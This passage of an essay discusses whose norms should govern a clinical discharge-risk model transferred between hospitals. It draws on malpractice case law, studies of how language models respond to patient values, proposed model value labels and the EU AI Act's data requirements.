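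An alarm does not show what has changed. B can find out by asking its consultants to judge a fixed set of old cases once a year, with the risk and the number of free beds stated. If they now keep patients they used to discharge, more often than their usual inconsistency would explain, their norm has probably changed. If their answers are the same but agreement on new patients has fallen, B should check the risk estimates first.

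How quickly B can respond depends on the repair it chose. A new threshold takes effect as soon as someone changes the number, and B can give a language model a new policy the same day. If B fine-tuned a model on past decisions, the model will keep giving the old advice until B has collected enough decisions made under the new norm to retrain it.

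## Deciding whose norms should govern at the new site

Hospital B can learn from repeated tests that its consultants' norms have changed, but the tests can't settle whether the model should change with them. Somebody has to choose whether the model should follow B's own norms, those of A's experts, a standard common to the whole profession, or the values of the patient concerned.

Three situations at B show where these conflict:

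- **Scarce beds:** B discharges patients with a 7% risk because sicker people are waiting for a bed.
- **A custom about age:** B's consultants discharge patients over 80 at risks of up to 20%, although another day in intensive care would help these patients as much as younger ones. The consultants learned this from their predecessors, and nobody asks the patients.
- **A rule that staff don't follow:** B's policy is to discharge everyone below 10%, but its staff keep patients who came off a ventilator that day.

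### The norms of Hospital B

The argument for B's own norms is that the people who know the conditions and answer for the results should set the standard. B's staff know how many nurses the ward has at night and how many people are waiting for a bed, and a norm that ignores such things will work badly. B also has to answer for the results to its patients, its funders and the courts.

This works well for scarce beds but badly for the custom about age. B's patients bear more of the consequences than B does, and a hospital may have a practice that nobody there chose or could defend. A supporter can reply that a norm should count only if B has adopted it openly, for reasons it would give to the patients affected. That excludes the custom about age. But the 10% rule would then prevail because of the reasons behind it, and being local would no longer be enough to justify following a norm.

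The argument also doesn't resolve the third situation until somebody decides whether B's norm is the written one or the one its staff follow.

### The norms of the better experts

Suppose A's patients do better than B's, even after adjusting for how ill they were. A's consultants then probably judge risk better, and people who predict the consequences of a decision more accurately tend to make better decisions. On this view, B should adopt A's norms along with its model.

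The argument is weak where it moves from skill at predicting outcomes to authority over values. A consultant who can tell a 7% risk from a 4% risk has no special authority on whether a bad discharge is 20 times as bad as an occupied bed or only ten times. Experience may still help, since someone who has treated many patients after a failed discharge may know better than a manager how bad it is. B therefore has good reason to ask A's consultants why they chose 5%, and to reconsider its own rule if their answer is convincing, but not to adopt the 5% without asking.

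"A's norms" can also mean either A's rule or the weights behind it. As shown earlier, the weights that give a 5% threshold at A give 10% at B if occupying a bed does twice as much harm there. A's consultants might therefore adopt B's rule if they moved to B. Suppose B keeps patients who have a 7% risk of a bad discharge, and each one delays a sicker patient, whose chance of dying rises by 10 percentage points as a result. Keeping 100 such patients would prevent at most seven bad discharges and cause about ten deaths, so few people at A would defend their rule in those conditions.

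### A standard for the whole profession

Another view is that neither hospital should decide alone. Patients with the same illness have an equal claim to competent care at any hospital, even if the hospitals have different habits. The profession has also seen far more patients than any one hospital, so its standard is less likely to be an accident of local history.

American courts have long had to choose between local and general standards when patients sue doctors for negligence. In Small v. Howard (1880), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a village doctor who had treated a badly cut wrist was required to have only the skill of doctors in similar places. Lawyers call this the locality rule. Its defenders pointed out that country doctors had poorer hospitals and little chance to keep up with new methods.

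The rule made it hard for patients to find an expert witness, since few local doctors would testify against a colleague. It also let a town's doctors set a low standard for themselves. The Massachusetts court abandoned it in Brune v. Belinkoff (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford had given a woman in childbirth 8 milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic and said this dose was customary there. Other evidence suggested that good practice required 5 milligrams or less. The trial judge had told the jurors that if New Bedford's doctors were 50% less skilled than Boston's, the defendant had only to match New Bedford's. The higher court rejected that instruction and compared the anaesthetist with the average qualified specialist, though it let juries consider the resources available to a doctor.

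Mississippi's supreme court drew the same distinction more explicitly in Hall v. Hilbun (1985). It held doctors everywhere to one standard of competence, but accepted that the care they owe depends on the staff, equipment and facilities reasonably available to them. Most states now use a national standard, at least for specialists, but a minority keep a local one. Idaho's statute compares doctors with others in the area served by the nearest hospital, and Tennessee's compares them with doctors in the same or a similar community.

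The distinction between competence and resources applies to the two hospitals. B can't excuse poor risk estimates by showing that all its consultants make them, but it can cite its shortage of beds. B's custom about age needs a better defence than that it is usual there. But malpractice law sets only a minimum. Courts in many states accept any of several approaches that respected doctors follow, so a court might well accept both 5% and 10%.

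The main difficulty with a professional standard is that it may not settle the question. More than half the units in Hiller and colleagues' survey had no specific criteria for discharge to a lower level of care. Even where formal standards exist, there may be many. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2025) cites a review that found 20 systems for sorting adult casualties after a disaster and no evidence that any was superior.

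A profession can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues describe an equation for kidney function that doctors use to decide, among other things, who may receive a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for whether the patient was Black. Major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay transplants, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race. If every hospital had been required to follow the general standard, the adjustment would have been harder to challenge.

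A defender of the standard can answer that it should serve as a minimum. The 20 systems share the principle of saving as many lives as possible with available resources while taking account of individual needs. This minimum rules out discharging older patients at twice the usual risk for no medical reason, but leaves hospitals free to choose between 5% and 10%. They should also be free to depart from the standard if they publish their reasons, as the hospitals that challenged the kidney equation did.

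### The patient's own values

Patients live with the result of a discharge and differ in how they weigh the possible results, but a fixed threshold applies one weighting to all of them. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to building such thresholds into diagnostic systems for this reason in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*. Some patients would accept many false alarms to avoid a missed disease and others would not, so clinicians need to find out what each patient values. By the same reasoning, a patient with a 7% risk who dreads intensive care should be able to leave it at A, and one who is terrified of the ward should be able to stay in intensive care at B.

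One way doctors can measure such values is the standard gamble, which Yu and colleagues describe. A patient chooses between a guaranteed number of years in poorer health and a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The doctor varies p until the patient has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.9, the patient values the poorer state at 90% of normal health. Since this takes time, researchers often survey a sample of the population instead, but the average can be wrong for a particular patient. Many intensive care patients are too ill to answer, so relatives have to say what the patient would have wanted.

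The harder problem is that if the patient who is terrified of the ward stays, somebody sicker may have to wait for a bed, and that person's values matter too. The best reply is to let patients decide only those trade-offs that fall mainly on themselves. A patient may then choose to leave at a 12% risk, or to stay at a 7% risk when beds are free, but may not keep a bed from someone who needs it more.

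A hospital can't assume that a model will use the patient values it is given. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case appeared once with no stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommendations were, from 1 to 5. Every answer acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. When a statement should have shifted the advice in a particular direction, one model's advice always shifted that way, and another's did so 62.5% of the time.

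A small shift isn't always a mistake, because some preferences shouldn't change the treatment much. Two cases and self-reported ratings are also weak evidence. But hospital staff who read only the explanations would have concluded that all four models responded fully to their patients.

### What each answer means for the three situations

The table assumes that A has no custom about age and no special rule for patients just off a ventilator.

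| Whose norms govern | Scarce beds | Custom about age | Rule that staff don't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B's | Discharge at 7% | The custom stays, unless B has to give reasons for its norms | No answer until B says which norm is its own |
| Hospital A's | Keep under A's rule, but perhaps discharge under A's weights | One threshold for all ages | Apply A's rule or weights, with no exception for ventilators |
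| The profession's | Discharge if the ward is safe and sicker patients need the beds | The custom ends | Either, if both are competent care |
| The patient's | The patient may leave, but can't keep the bed from someone sicker | Ask each patient | Ask each patient if beds are free |

B can apply different rows to different decisions. The most defensible arrangement uses the professional standard as a minimum and lets B decide openly how to share its beds above that minimum. Within those limits, patients' values should settle the trade-offs that mainly affect them. B should hear what A's experts know about risk, and their reasons, before it sets a threshold.

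Under this arrangement, B may discharge at 7% while sicker patients are waiting, and the model should not learn the custom about age, even though leaving it out makes the model less accurate at predicting what B's consultants will do. B should investigate the ventilator practice before deciding whether to keep it. If patients just off a ventilator do worse than the model predicts, the staff know something that the model and the policy leave out, and B should correct both. Otherwise, B should ask the staff whether they have another reason for the practice, and change it if they don't.

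The arrangement is open to abuse because a hospital can create its own shortages. If B closed beds to save money, the "scarcity" would be its managers' choice, much as some treatments Watson recommended were unavailable only because nobody would pay for them. B should state who decided how many beds to have, and it should review the 10% rule whenever that number changes.

### One model in place of many doctors

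Even a well-chosen norm may do harm if it is applied to every patient. Chandak and colleagues found varied and often defensible priorities among physicians, and a single model used everywhere would replace these with one set. Its errors would also be harder to notice, since there would be no other practice to compare the results with.

Small biases can have large effects when they operate at scale. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could redirect billions of dollars if it happened across the whole system.

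However, much of the variety between doctors is hard to defend. In 1973, John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that the rate of tonsil removal differed more than tenfold between areas of Vermont. Wennberg later called variation unwarranted if illness, medical evidence and patients' preferences cannot explain it. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences do. Such variety doesn't serve patients' values. If a rota decides whether a patient at B sees a strict or a lenient consultant, the patient gets that consultant's norm by chance.

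Losing variety does harm only where doctors disagree for good reasons or patients can choose between doctors. A model that gave the same advice on the same facts would remove occasion noise, which helps no one. It should still give different advice to patients who want different things.

Using several models might preserve more of the range. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that the 12 models they tested were less varied than the physicians. The average distance between two models' priorities was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians, on a scale where 0 means identical. But a patient normally encounters only the model the hospital has installed. The researchers discuss putting several models on a "jury", which would cost more and take longer, and note that somebody would still have to choose its members and decide how to count their votes. B could more cheaply mark cases on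 which its own consultants disagree and show the split beside the advice.

### The Human Values Project

Choosing between norms would be easier if hospitals knew what different communities think. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to find out. Its main part would be a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, which would record the decisions that lay people and professionals make in many clinical settings, and the decisions they think are right. Recording both would help with the third situation at B, where practice and policy differ.

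According to Harvard Magazine, the project aims to test language models in places including rural India and cities in China and the United States, and to see whether developers can adjust them to local values. Asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by postcode, Kohane replied that models can and should reflect local differences.

The closest published results, both described earlier, are much narrower. Kohane's triage test used one physician's decisions, and the VALUEPRISM study used those of 25 physicians in the United States. Neither study surveyed patients or compared countries.

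A complete survey would not fully settle the question. Even if most people in B's region approved of the custom of discharging older patients sooner, patients over 80 could still reasonably object to it.

### Labels that disclose a model's values

Until such data exist, B can at least ask what values a model already has. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026) proposes a "Values In the Model" label for this purpose. Kohane led the work as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

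The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system that a hospital has tuned to earn fees might recommend a scan, while one tuned by an insurer might recommend waiting. Both recommendations could be medically reasonable, so the man's doctor might not notice the motive behind either. The proposed label would state any viewpoint the developer built in, report how the system behaved on a library of cases in which values conflict, and show how closely the system's choices matched those of different groups, such as patients, clinicians and insurers. The proposal separates decisions about sharing resources from decisions about one patient's care, the same distinction that limits a patient's claim to a bed.

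Basu's experiment was an early attempt to produce data for these labels. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its recommendations 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. GPT-5.2's rating was 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case. Basu concludes that labels would have to be specific to each field of medicine, but with only one case per field, the difference could have come from the case rather than the field.

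Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to patients' values on the heart case. Two of them raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of the eight statements tested to five. One asked the model to score each option against the patient's values, and the other asked it to disclose its own default values.

Developers may train new models on the published cases, which would make the results on a label look better than the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the proposal includes refreshing the library regularly. A label for a general model also gives little information about a threshold for discharge. B could ask A for a simpler label for its model, listing the 5% rule, the number of beds at the time, the consultants who made the decisions and how often they disagreed.

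### What EU law requires

If B is in the European Union, the AI Act will regulate some of this. The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. Under Article 10(4), the data must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the system's intended use, as far as its purpose requires. The European Commission's *Article 42* adds a presumption that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. A model trained and tested only at A would have trouble relying on this presumption at B.

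The requirement doesn't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to delay it, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists by name, which include triage of emergency patients, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

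A discharge model would probably fall under the later date. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI medical devices count as high-risk, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves. The device industry asked for a separate route under the existing medical device rules, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that it did not get one.

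Article 10(4) concerns data and doesn't settle whose norms should govern. It's unclear whether a "behavioural" setting, in its wording, includes the norms of local doctors. Training on B's own decisions might satisfy it and still teach the model the custom about age. But Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases likely to affect people's health and safety and to take steps against them, so local data alone would not be enough. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. For A's labels, that means saying whether "keep" records a high risk, a low threshold or both.

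These duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. B could become the provider if it substantially modified A's model, so it should take legal advice before fine-tuning.

### Who should approve the transfer

B's medical director, or whoever is responsible for the quality of care there, should sign the approval. A's consultants aren't responsible for B's patients, and the technical team has no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Before signing, the director should hear from the intensive care consultants, staff on the ward that will receive the patients, the bed manager, and former patients or their families. At least one of them should be able to speak for older patients.

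They should all have seen the following:

| Evidence | What it helps them decide |
|---|---|
| A's rules, bed numbers and disagreements between its consultants | Whether the labels reflect a norm that B could want |
| The list of differences between the hospitals, with the assumptions about what they share | Which of A's results B is relying on without a test |
| Results of the silent trial for each large group of patients, including those over 80 | Whether the risk estimates are good enough for all of them |
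| A sample of disagreements, with the reasons for each | Whether the model or B's practice should change |
| The number of patients who would gain or lose under each threshold | How much risk to accept |

The last item should be given in plain figures. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a 5% threshold would prevent ten more bad discharges than a 10% threshold and cause 140 more needless stays. The director has to decide whether preventing one bad discharge is worth 14 needless stays. At B, where people are waiting for those beds, the answer may be no, but the director should record the decision and the reasons. The approval should also have an end date and lapse sooner if the number of beds or the written rule changes.

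If the group can't agree on a threshold, B can still use the model's risk estimates, provided they passed the local test. It would show the consultants the estimate without advising them to keep or discharge the patient, and leave the decision to them and the patient until the hospital has settled its norm.
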